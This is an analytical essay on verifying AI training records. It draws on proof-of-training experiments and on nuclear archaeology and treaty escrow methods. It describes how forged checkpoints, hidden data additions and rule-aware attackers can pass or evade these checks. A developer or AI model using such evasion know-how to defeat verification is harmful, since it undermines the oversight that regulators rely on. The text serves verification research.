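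When the transcript was true, the model's memorisation of given training data was on average highest at the checkpoint right after it trained on that data. A sample of 1 percent of the data was enough to show this, and the effect was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the updates become smaller, but was still visible in the last checkpoints of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters.

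The researchers then simulated several false transcripts. One joined the first part of a GPT-2 run to the later part of another run. The weights jumped at the join, and the checkpoints after it showed no memorisation of the data from before it. Another transcript contained artificial checkpoints between two real ones. Its validation losses looked normal, but the expected memorisation was absent in both GPT-2 and the largest Pythia model.

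Further experiments tested omissions of 5, 50 and 95 percent of one segment's data. The upper limit $\lambda$ was close to zero for honest GPT-2 segments and consistently distinguished them from segments with even the smallest omission. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but was too loose to be useful on the 70-million-parameter one.

Secretly added data was much harder to find. The memorisation test showed no difference, because the verifier doesn't know which extra examples to test and the model has still memorised all the declared ones. But in GPT-2, rerunning the segment exposed an addition of computer code equal to 5 percent of that segment, which is about 25 million tokens, or 0.3 percent of the whole run. In the smallest Pythia model, reruns detected an addition of one thirty-second of a segment, about 0.02 percent of the run.

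These figures assume that the verifier reruns the right segment. A verifier who reruns three of the 143 segments at random has about a 2 percent chance of including any particular one. Larger additions left a visible spike in the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which the verifier can use to choose which segment to rerun. Choi and colleagues warned that their checks would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and they did not claim to detect backdoors or individual copyrighted works.

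This is a problem for rules that forbid certain data, because a developer who breaks such a rule will usually want to hide data it added. The test that takes little compute is good at confirming that the developer used the data it declared, but proving that it used nothing else requires reruns that take a lot of compute.

### What the checks cost

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests need as little as 1.3 percent of the computation used in training. The verifier computes losses for four samples per segment, each the size of 1 percent of the segment's data. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the total is 4 × 0.01 / 3, or about 1.3 percent.

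That figure excludes the reruns. In the GPT-2 run, each of the 18 segments is 5.6 percent of the training, so two reruns would bring the total to more than 12 percent. With Pythia's 143 segments, two reruns would add only 1.4 percent. Frequent checkpoints therefore reduce the computation needed for verification, but the developer has to store more of them.

### Why honest reruns differ

Rounding is the main source of false alarms. A computer rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. Suppose it keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

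A graphics chip divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different types of chips divide the work differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. The differences in the results are tiny at first, but they accumulate because every training step starts from the result of the previous one.

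In 2021, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same initial weights and the same batches. The two final models were about 95 percent as far apart as two models trained independently. Repeating a single step produced an error of only about 0.1 percent of that distance. This is why a verifier reruns short segments from saved checkpoints instead of repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights.

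Software settings that force a fixed order of operations reduced the difference over the whole run to 57 percent. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they had no real effect for the larger ResNet-50. In their later tests, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of chip, but not across types. A verifier with the same type of chip as the developer therefore has a considerable advantage. Choi and colleagues noted that this may be hard to arrange if the developer uses its own proprietary chips.

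### False accusations and missed violations

A stricter tolerance turns more of this noise into false accusations, and a looser one lets more false records pass. The 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show that a badly calibrated test can cause both problems. In these experiments, the error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the recorded weights did not change during the segment. The verifier reruns segments of its own training, takes the largest error, and sets the tolerance at ten times that value.

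This worked well for two of the three model types, and no honest run of either failed. The third was a convolutional network that classified pictures of cats and dogs, and its reruns were noisier. Its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. About 3 percent of the honest runs failed the rerun test, but a forged segment passed. The trainer had stopped after 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the resulting error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

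Whether a false-alarm rate of 3 percent is acceptable depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 training runs, of which ten have false transcripts, and the test catches 95 percent of the false ones. The test will flag nine or ten of the false transcripts and about 30 of the 990 honest ones, so three out of four accused developers will be innocent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, about 95 percent of the accused would be guilty. A presumption of violation after a failed test would be hard to defend at the 3 percent rate but fairly easy to defend at the 0.05 percent rate.

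False alarms also add up within a single audit. If each honest segment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the verifier checks 50, an honest developer has about a 5 percent chance of at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

Choi and colleagues recommended rerunning a failed segment several times to see whether the recorded weights lie clearly outside the normal variation. This should remove many accidental failures, but it will help less if the cause is persistent, such as a different chip or a software update that the developer forgot to record. They treated a failure as strong evidence of a false transcript and a reason to investigate further. That seems about right, since nobody has measured the test's error rates on large models.

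### Reducing the noise

Srivastava and colleagues tried to make the tolerance unnecessary. In their method, the trainer computes with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer of the network, which usually removes the differences between chips. Occasionally two chips' results fall just on either side of the point where rounding changes direction, so they round to different values. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and the auditor copies them in these borderline cases.

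With this method, an auditor using a different type of chip reproduced the trainer's weights exactly. It worked for every pairing of three Nvidia chip types, both in training ResNet-50 from scratch and in fine-tuning a GPT-2 model of 117 million parameters. Because the weights match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes. If the hashes differ, they can narrow down the dispute as in Verde, and a judge needs to repeat only a small part of the training.

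The prototype increased the trainer's time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. The auditor also repeats the entire run, which would be expensive for a large model, although the same logs could presumably support exact checks of selected segments. Storage is the main limitation, since the GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the 8.8 billion tokens in Choi and colleagues' experiment would need more than 300 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so a way of predicting which decisions matter could make the log much smaller.

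*OVIG* (2026) instead accepts the noise and measures it more carefully. The verifier compares gradients instead of weights, because later operations in an update can mask a deviation in the weights. It also compares the whole distribution of differences, since an average over millions of values can hide a change to a few of them. The limit on acceptable differences comes from running the same honest training on different chips beforehand.

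Across language, vision and diffusion (image-generating) models on ten GPUs, the false-rejection rate stayed below 0.5 percent when the training configuration was unchanged. When the researchers reused the limit for other datasets, settings and chips, the rate averaged 0.055 percent and never exceeded 1.1 percent. None of the attacks they tested succeeded against this method, but an attacker who knew the rules got past both Proof-of-Learning and the memorisation-based check in at least one setting each.

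These numbers are encouraging, but the protocol covers only deviations that measurably change the gradients, and it excludes direct tampering with the optimizer's state. Keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage for one language model by a factor of almost 2,000, but longer segments accumulate more noise and may need a looser limit.

### Which models the tests have reached

| Experiment | Models | Training |
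|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 | image classifiers, from scratch |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 and Pythia, 70 million to 1 billion parameters | language models, from scratch |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50 and GPT-2, up to 117 million parameters | from scratch and fine-tuning |
| *OVIG*, 2026 | language, vision and diffusion models | further training of existing models |
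| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | three small networks, up to 500,000 parameters | from scratch |
| Liu and Sharma, 2026 | language models, 100 million to 2 billion parameters | including runs on several machines |

The table leaves out two works from 2025, Verde and the provenance test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, because neither checks whether a single developer's transcript is true.

Liu and Sharma avoid the problem of different chips by replaying randomly chosen updates while the training is under way. The fingerprint they record at each update combines many weights, so a cheat would have to alter many of them to keep it unchanged, which makes the change easier for a replay to detect. They prove that an honest trainer always passes if the replay is exact. The system also works on training spread over many machines, which matters because large developers train this way.

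These experiments are much smaller than the largest training runs. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The forbidden run in Shavit's inspection example is 1.5 million times larger. Memorisation became clearer with size in the models tested, which is encouraging, but the effects of numerical noise may not scale as favourably.

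Reinforcement learning remains a problem, as it was for Shavit. Choi and colleagues exclude it, and *OVIG* requires a published dataset and batch schedule before training begins, which seems to exclude it too.

### What the experiments assume

The most important assumption is that the verifier is allowed to see the data. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer hands over its training data, code and checkpoints, and that the verifier keeps them secret. Srivastava and colleagues need an auditor the trainer trusts with the weights, and *OVIG* offers no data privacy once a dispute begins. A company might give this kind of access to an auditor it has hired, but a state is unlikely to give it to a rival.

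Checking only some segments limits how much training data the trainer discloses, but less so when the run passes through the data many times. Under the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the trainer can withhold its examples until the verifier asks for those in a particular segment. A verifier that checks a tenth of a one-epoch run sees a tenth of the data. But their image classifiers went through the data 200 times in changing order, so a verifier checking a tenth of each epoch would eventually see practically every example.

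Like Shavit, Choi and colleagues suggest having a trusted cluster handle the full data, so that the verifier receives only hashes. Liu and Sharma let a verifier check whether a particular example was in the training data without seeing the rest, but their method depends on a protected program running on the trainer's machines. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would reveal even less, but Srivastava and colleagues report that one such protocol took 22 minutes for a single step of a 10-million-parameter network.

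The researchers also assume an honest verifier, or at least a committee of verifiers with an honest majority, and they test only the forgeries they thought of. Nguyen and colleagues tried one way of fabricating a run and did not test records designed to survive a rerun. A state with a strong reason to cheat would probably put more work into its forgeries than the researchers did.

Nearly all the tests begin with a complete transcript. If an honest developer has lost one checkpoint, the verifier can train from the previous checkpoint through to the next, but the segment will be longer and the result noisier. If the developer has lost the ordered list of data, the verifier can't rerun the training or recompute the seed, so the reproduction error is undefined.

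Srivastava and colleagues propose a rule for records that the trainer withholds. Normally the auditor has to prove its accusation by showing where the training went wrong. But if the trainer doesn't supply a requested hash from its tree within a set time, the trainer can count as having failed the audit. That seems reasonable for a 32-byte hash that every honest trainer should have. The rule would be much harsher for a checkpoint of several terabytes on a failed disk.

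## Nuclear production declarations and nuclear archaeology

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with lost and doubtful production records since the early 1990s. When a state with a nuclear programme accepts inspections, it declares how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) it holds, and the inspectors must determine whether it made more than that. They can read its operating records. They can also look for physical traces of past production in reactors and waste, a practice called nuclear archaeology. An AI inspector would face a similar question about past training runs, with far fewer physical traces to examine.

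### What a state declares

A state that joins the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, and submit an initial declaration of its nuclear material. The agency checks the declaration for correctness and completeness. The state has no legal duty to explain its past in detail, as Göttsche (2023) points out in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. But it has a reason to, because the agency must resolve every anomaly before it will conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. A state that leaves anomalies unexplained may wait years for that conclusion, even if the agency has found no violation.

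The amount of material available for weapons is what remains after a subtraction. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, write it as

$M_W = M_P - M_T - M_L - M_U$

where $M_P$ is everything the state produced, $M_T$ what it used up in weapons tests, $M_L$ what it lost to waste, and $M_U$ what it put to other uses, such as reactor fuel. All four figures are uncertain, and a state can cheat on any of them. It could hide plutonium by overstating its losses just as well as by understating its production.

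Honest states have trouble with this calculation too. In 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records showed, in theory enough for hundreds of weapons, and Göttsche says it is unclear whether the missing material ever existed. The American estimate of plutonium lost to waste was 3.4 tonnes in 1996 and has since risen to 12.7 tonnes. In Britain, many early records no longer exist, and some surviving figures have no units.

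### Traces in the reactor

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and decays, within days, to plutonium-239. A production reactor makes about one gram for every megawatt-day of energy it releases. Some neutrons instead hit the graphite or steel around the fuel and turn a few of the atoms there into long-lived radioactive ones. Operators replace the fuel but leave this structure in place, so the radioactive atoms build up in it over the reactor's whole life.

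Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed using this trace to check declarations. As long as only a small share of the original atoms has changed, the number of new radioactive atoms is

$N_y \approx N_x \, \sigma \, \Phi$

Here $N_x$ is the number of original atoms, $\sigma$ measures how readily they absorb a neutron, and $\Phi$ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Graphite contains a little calcium-40, for which $\sigma$ is $0.41 \times 10^{-24}$ square centimetres. A reactor that has run for decades might reach a $\Phi$ of $10^{22}$, which would turn about 0.4 percent of its calcium-40 into calcium-41. If the declared operating history implies only 0.2 percent, the reactor has produced about twice as many neutrons as the state declared.

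Fetter began with 67 long-lived radioactive isotopes that don't occur in nature, and only ten met all his conditions. Carbon-14 in graphite forms from traces of nitrogen as well as from the carbon itself, and the amount of nitrogen varies over the reactor's life, so calcium-41 and nickel-59 are better suited.

Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points and combine the results with a computer model of the core. Fetter expected the estimate to be accurate to about 10 percent, with most of the error coming from the model and from gaps in what inspectors know about the reactor's design and operation. He also noted that inspectors cannot tell from the trace what the neutrons were used to make. Some reactors make tritium as well as plutonium, and for those reactors inspectors can check only whether the two declared amounts together fit the neutron count.

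Over the next two decades, researchers at an American government laboratory developed the method and demonstrated it at full scale on a British power reactor. Wood and colleagues, who worked there, report a standard error below 2 percent for well-characterised graphite reactors. They also calculated how accurate the method could be for Russia's thirteen production reactors, which made about 145 tonnes of plutonium. Allowing for losses in reprocessing, they assumed an error of about 3.2 percent for each reactor. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 1.5 tonnes, enough for more than 350 warheads at four kilograms each. But if every estimate is wrong in the same direction, for instance because of a shared flaw in the model, the errors add up to 4.7 tonnes.

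### Traces of enrichment

Past production of enriched uranium is much harder to reconstruct. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, with 0.711 percent uranium-235, and splits it into a richer product and a poorer waste, the tails. Since no uranium-235 disappears on the way, the mass of the product follows from the mass of the tails:

$M_{\text{product}} = M_{\text{tails}} \cdot \frac{x_{\text{feed}} - x_{\text{tails}}}{x_{\text{product}} - x_{\text{feed}}}$

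Each $x$ is the share of uranium-235. A thousand kilograms of tails at 0.2 percent could come from making about 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at 93 percent, or about 220 kilograms of reactor fuel at 3 percent. An inspector who measures only the uranium-235 in the tails can't tell which was made.

Fetter's second method uses a rarer isotope, uranium-234, to tell whether a plant made fuel or weapons-grade uranium. Uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235, so the plant separates it more readily, and a plant that enriches further leaves less of it in the tails. By his calculation, tails at 0.2 percent uranium-235 contain 7.19 parts per million of uranium-234 if the product was 3 percent fuel, and 6.4 if it was weapons-grade. A laboratory can easily measure that difference. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 percent from sample to sample, which is about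 as large as the effect, so inspectors also need to know which ore the plant used or have a sample of the product.

They also need the tails. Fetter thought a large part of them would be hard to hide, since concealing a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, call hiding tails trivially easy. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on how much a state wants to hide. By the figures above, producing 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, leaves under three tonnes of tails, and a large American storage tank holds about 14 tonnes.

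Connick and colleagues looked for physical evidence of past enrichment in the plant itself. Uranium gas gives off alpha particles, which damage the plastic gaskets between pipes to a depth of about 20 micrometres. The damage makes the plastic more crystalline, so it releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. From laboratory samples irradiated with a particle accelerator, they estimated that the plastic releases 18.9 joules per gram if unexposed, 20.5 after exposure to uranium enriched to 5 percent, and 27.3 after exposure to uranium enriched to 90 percent. An inspector with one gasket can't distinguish a little weapons-grade uranium from about 280 times as much reactor fuel, but can with a second gasket from elsewhere in the plant. The method still has to be validated on gaskets from a working plant.

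### How much remains uncertain

Wood and colleagues compiled estimates for states that have published little about their production. The figures date from around 2011 and are in tonnes:

| Country | HEU stock | Weapons-grade plutonium stock |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 737 ± 120 | 128 ± 8 |
| France | 30.6 ± 6 | 6 ± 1.8 |
| China | 16 ± 4 | 1.8 ± 0.5 |

The uncertainty about Russian HEU is larger than all the HEU produced outside Russia and the United States. Connick and colleagues equate 120 tonnes of HEU with about 5,000 weapons. Göttsche cites an estimate that the world held 1,200 tonnes of HEU and 530 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2019, including civilian stocks. The graphite method could reduce the plutonium uncertainties considerably, but states would have to let inspectors into the reactors first.

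### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once. In 1990, according to the declaration, it had reprocessed some damaged fuel rods from its graphite reactor at Yongbyon, containing 84 grams of plutonium, and the rest of the first fuel load was still in the reactor. (Fetter, writing the following year, has North Korea denying that it had separated any plutonium. Göttsche's account is the more detailed, and in it inspectors measured the separated plutonium.)

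Reprocessing dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium, but a little ends up in the waste. If there was only one batch, the plutonium in the waste and the product should have the same mix of isotopes. Inspectors found 2.4 percent plutonium-240 in the product and about 2.25 percent in the waste. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so some of the plutonium in the waste must have come from other fuel that had spent less time there.

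This comparison reveals a second batch but not its size. Suppose a share $s$ of the plutonium in the waste came from an undeclared batch with $p$ percent plutonium-240:

$2.4\,(1-s) + p\,s = 2.25$

The undeclared batch supplied half of the plutonium in the waste if $p$ is 2.1, but only a sixth if $p$ is 1.5. The agency could not fully reconstruct the history, but it concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium produced in the graphite reactor, a nearby research reactor or both.

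North Korea had to make a declaration, and the inspectors had to find evidence against it. They found that evidence in the waste without relying on any presumption, but they couldn't establish the true amount produced. A presumption might have been more useful for that. Inspectors could have assumed that North Korea had produced the most the two reactors could make, and left it to North Korea to prove a smaller amount.

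Measuring more isotopes would help with both amounts and dates. Göttsche describes a hypothetical state that declares one reprocessing campaign and hides another. A computer analysis of the isotopes in the mixed waste correctly recovered the age of each batch, 30 and 10 years, and how heavily the reactor had used the fuel. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) applied a similar analysis to 600 simulated samples from three reactor types. It misidentified the reactor type once and was inconclusive once. These results depend on an assumed error of 10 percent in each isotope ratio.

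Analysts using this method can assume the declared campaign took place and work out what else must have happened to produce the waste. A partly true declaration therefore makes undeclared activity easier to find.

### South Africa's declaration

South Africa gave inspectors far more information. During visits in 1992 and 1993, they received thousands of pages of operating records, from which they could calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have. A declared stock well below that figure would have suggested hidden material.

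South Africa didn't know exactly how much uranium-235 remained in its enrichment waste, or tails, and whatever was not in the tails had to be in the product. It calculated that this made the expected amount of uranium-235 in the HEU uncertain by plus or minus 526 kilograms, with 95 percent confidence. South Africa reported that the actual gap between the expected and measured stock was less than a fifth of that, or under about 105 kilograms. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declaration was consistent with the operating history.

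That conclusion is weaker than it may appear, since 105 kilograms could make seven or eight bombs. The agency could not strictly rule out that South Africa had produced more HEU than it declared. Judging a gap by the uncertainty around it also lets a state with poor measurements get away with a larger gap.

The researcher Thomas Cochran proposed measuring the tails again, more accurately. Inspectors eventually spent several years measuring the various forms of waste in full, and only then stated that the HEU was fully accounted for. South Africa also opened its records on the HEU parts of its weapons, which helped convince the agency that no further warheads existed.

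South Africa had to produce most of the evidence, but nobody required it to prove that it had no hidden HEU, which it could hardly have done in 1993. The inspectors accepted the gap for the time being because it had a plausible cause and the state was cooperating, and they kept measuring. An honest AI developer with incomplete logs would probably want the same treatment, but it worked in South Africa because inspectors could still measure the tails.

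### Surviving records and the JEEP II test

Inspectors can't always take samples from a reactor, because the state may have dismantled it or its core may have too little permanent structure. In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to reconstruct a reactor's history from its records. North Korea had set a precedent in 2008, when it handed over 18,000 pages of records to support a later plutonium declaration, though little about the outcome has become public.

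One example is JEEP II, a two-megawatt research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators recorded every startup and shutdown by hand in logbooks, all of which survive. Chart recorders also plotted sensor readings on rolls of paper, using about 700 metres in a typical year, until digital recorders replaced them. Only about 75 rolls remain, on shelves labelled with an instruction to discard them after five years. No regulation set how long to keep the logbooks or the rolls. If missing records were strictly presumed to count against the operator, staff who had followed the label would have destroyed evidence they needed.

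Reistad and colleagues tested the method on one week of records from early 2010. A paper roll showed the temperature of the cooling water as it entered and left the core, and a digital file held the current from radiation detectors, recorded every 20 seconds. Both rise and fall with the reactor's power, but the sensors are independent, so a forger would have to alter both records consistently, and the logbook as well. The reactor had run for the equivalent of 4.68 days at its full power of two megawatts, which comes to 9.36 megawatt-days. By Fetter's rule of thumb, a production reactor would have made about nine grams of plutonium while generating that much energy. Repeating the calculation for every week of a production reactor's life would give its total production.

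Records and samples make up for each other's weaknesses. A graphite sample shows the total neutron exposure but not when it occurred, while a logbook gives the dates, as well as details that make the model of the core more accurate. Insiders could invent a self-consistent operating history, but it would be much harder to invent one that also matches the isotopes in the core and the waste.

Forensic experts can date ink and detect the imprint of handwriting up to seven sheets below the original. Still, Reistad and colleagues expect that inspectors would turn to physical samples if they still had serious doubts about the records. They also wonder why a state would forge records when it could claim to have lost the real ones. Presuming a violation when records are missing deliberately removes that excuse, but it also gives cheats a stronger reason to forge them. An AI agreement with such a rule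 would therefore depend even more on tests that can detect a false transcript.

### How far the analogy goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the comparison because the technologies differ so much. Hatz replies that writers often use the comparison as a source of concepts or warnings, and that a difference can itself be a lesson. For production records, some of the differences are severe.

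A state can't easily remove the trace that neutrons leave in a reactor without removing the core. An ordinary chip keeps nothing once the next job has overwritten its memory, which is why Shavit wanted chips to log what they held. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that a model's weights retain some trace of the training data, but a developer can change the weights by further training or delete them.

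Inspectors also can't use material balances to account for models as they do for plutonium. Ten kilograms of plutonium means that somebody made ten kilograms, but the same weights on five computers may come from one training run and four copies, or from a theft. A deleted model also leaves no equivalent of the tails left by uranium enrichment. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear counterpart.

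Computing power is a better candidate for a balance, because nobody can use the same hour on a chip twice. The closest nuclear equivalent is probably separative work, which measures the effort an enrichment plant has put in, because the same work can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. According to Wood and colleagues, an uncertainty of 5 percent in Russia's total separative work accounts for about 100 of the 120 tonnes of uncertainty in its HEU. In Shavit's example, 100,000 chips can perform $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 30 days. A 5 percent error in accounting for their use would be $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than the entire forbidden run.

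Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. Three of them show the range:

- An open-source database of news, publications and trade data rates high for feasibility, since researchers could build one without anybody's permission.
- Voluntary reporting beyond what the rules require rates medium, because developers would have to agree to it.
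- The itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility becomes a confidential list of all hardware at a data centre. This rates low, because it needs an international body with the power to demand it.

The tool most like nuclear accounting is thus the furthest from use, and even it would count chips, not models. Krawec stresses that the agency compares information from states, inspections and other sources, which can reveal an error or lie in any one of them.

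Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and each grew out of a weaker one. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips could be reduced to a level that states have managed before. This would require secure, affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and a limited system that states set up early and can expand quickly. However, the conclusion concerns large-scale training on specialised chips and doesn't establish that inspectors could reconstruct the history of a particular model.

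Baker also describes how, before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most seriously in Iraq. Inspectors who only checked submitted training transcripts would likewise miss undeclared training runs.

Records made at the time help in both nuclear production and AI development. The United States collected only limited accounting data until 1970, and 68 percent of its plutonium discrepancy dates from before the late 1960s. Better instruments explain part of the later improvement, but later efforts have not closed the early gap.

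### Models older than the agreement

An AI agreement would have a similar early period, because developers have already trained many models without committing to anything. Its baseline declaration would mainly have to separate these models from later ones, so that nobody could pass off a new, forbidden model as an old one. It would need to cover at least:

- the hash of the final weights of every model above the agreed size, including unreleased ones
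- the approximate dates, computing power and data used for each model, and any earlier model it derives from
- hashes of whatever logs, data lists and checkpoints survive, with a note of what is missing and why
- the developer's chips, when it acquired them, and roughly what it used them for
- all training runs still in progress on the starting date, with a hash of the latest checkpoint

Reistad and colleagues did something close to the third item. They published the hash of the digital file from 2010, so anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed since they opened it in July 2021. The hash can't show whether anyone changed it in the eleven years before that. Old training logs would have the same problem, because a developer who expected an agreement could alter them before they were hashed. Hashing archives now, before any negotiations, would leave less time for that. It would also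 help to question the people who ran the training while they are still available. The researchers would have struggled to interpret some of the JEEP II entries without an experienced operator from the reactor.

Nobody had a duty to keep records before the agreement, so it would be unfair to presume a violation because those records are missing. But if inspectors later find a large model that is not on the list, they could reasonably presume that the developer trained it after the starting date. The developer could rebut this with evidence from a third party, such as a copy that the third party downloaded before that date.

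Developers will also make honest mistakes, as the changing American waste figures suggest. They need a chance to correct the list, but a developer that deliberately left a model out could also claim to have forgotten it. One compromise would be to allow corrections freely for about a year and then require independent proof of a model's age.

Further training of an old model is harder to verify. The transcript can't begin with random weights from a known seed, so it has to begin with the weights in the baseline declaration, and it can't verify what the developer did before then. A developer could train a model extensively just before the deadline and declare the result as its starting point. The account of chips and their use would let inspectors judge roughly whether the declared models explain the computing power available, but the margin of error could hide a sizeable training run.

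Developers may object to listing unreleased models. A sealed declaration, which fixes the entries without revealing them, could partly address that objection. Göttsche describes a related idea for nuclear disarmament called deferred verification. A state declares all its weapons-usable material but keeps some of it in a closed segment, and inspectors measure that material only when it leaves the segment. A developer could likewise keep an old model closed to inspectors until it releases the model or trains it further.

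## Sealed declarations for nuclear treaties

The idea of a sealed declaration comes from nuclear arms control, where states have often refused to declare their weapons. In 1995 the United States proposed that it and Russia confidentially exchange data on their stocks of warheads and nuclear material, and on how many warheads they had dismantled each year since 1980. Russia declined to discuss the proposal. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains that states refuse to exchange detailed data until they trust each other, but can hardly build that trust without the data. While they wait, they lose the chance to confirm what the other side is assembling or dismantling.

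*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) uses North Korea as its example. The United States had asked North Korea to declare the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons, along with every facility that had made or stored them. If North Korea did so and the talks then collapsed, the United States would have a list of targets. But an agreement without any declaration would leave inspectors with nothing to check. The paper suggests that North Korea write the complete declaration at the start and hand over only a cryptographic commitment to it.

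### The escrow, step by step

1. The state writes down every site and what it keeps there.
2. It arranges the entries in a hash tree and publishes the root, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.
3. Before an inspection, it opens the entry for one site and supplies the hashes that connect it to the root.
4. The inspectors confirm the connection, visit the site and compare what they find with the entry. They may also tag the items so that they can recognise them later.
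5. As the negotiations progress, the two sides repeat steps 3 and 4 until the state has opened everything.

Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with points about a mile apart. This gives 151,200 squares, each with its own entry in the tree. North Korea would declare most of them empty, since it probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare. The tree is the same size however many sites there are, so an opponent can't work out their number from it. Opening one entry takes 18 additional hashes.

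The state can also open an entry in layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, plus a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer holds the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The state could therefore admit that a site exists months before it reveals what is there.

The entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, so the state can't have computed the commitment before they issued that number. If the inspectors record when they receive the root, they know the earliest and latest dates the state could have made the commitment.

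Under the proposed freeze, the state promises not to move weapons between sites, so an entry should still be true when the inspectors arrive. The state has to decide whether to lie before it knows which entries the inspectors will see first, and it can't correct a lie afterwards. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) had already suggested that nuclear-armed states make such commitments before any agreement exists, so that they could later document the history of individual weapons.

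### False entries and missing ones

Suppose a state declares six sites, A to F, and lies about D, where it has 14 warheads but declares 10. Inspectors visit the sites one at a time in random order. They have a one in six chance of discovering the lie on the first visit and an even chance within three visits.

In general, if $f$ of $N$ entries are false and the inspectors open $n$ of them, the probability that they miss every false one is

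$P_{\text{miss}} = \binom{N-f}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$

If the state lies about two of its six sites, inspectors who visit three at random miss both lies with a probability of 4/20, so they catch the state 80 percent of the time. For a declaration of 150 sites with 15 false entries, 21 visits have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one entry is false, the chance falls to 14 percent. Random openings are therefore likely to expose a declaration with many false entries but unlikely to find a single lie.

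These figures assume that the inspectors choose the order of the sites. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea may prefer to set the order itself and begin with sites the United States already knows about. It could then leave D until last.

The state might also have a seventh site, G, that it left out of its declaration. The inspectors could visit all six declared sites and find every entry correct without learning anything about G, because they choose sites from a list that doesn't contain it.

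With the grid, the state has to go a little further and commit to the false statement that G's square is empty. Random openings could expose this, but a thousand of them would have less than a 1 percent chance of including the right square, and checking them would mean searching about a thousand square miles, much of it mountain and forest. The entry is much more useful when the United States already suspects a particular place. It can then name the coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether it declared a site there. If it didn't, the inspectors carry out a special inspection; otherwise they wait their turn. The treaty would have to limit the number of such questions, or the United States could go square by square until it had the whole map.

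Inspectors can also find omissions by picking objects and checking whether they are on the list. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, proposed this for the tanks, aircraft and other equipment of NATO and the Soviet bloc, some 60,000 items on each side. Every item would carry a numbered tag, and every battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its equipment each day. Inspectors would pick a battalion, have its list decrypted, search the area and look up the first 23 items they found. If the list omitted a tenth of the equipment, all 23 items would be on it with probability $0.9^{23}$, or about 9 percent. Without tags, inspectors at a battalion with 200 declared tanks would have to count more than 200 to detect a violation.

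This works only for equipment that inspectors can find. *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, 2021) describes a version for warheads that avoids measuring them. Inspectors accept every item that the state declares to be a warhead, and use simple radiation detectors to confirm that other containers at the site don't hold one. This lets them discover an undeclared fifth warhead next to four declared ones, but for G they still need satellites, informants or some other reason to look.

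### Entries that are easy to guess

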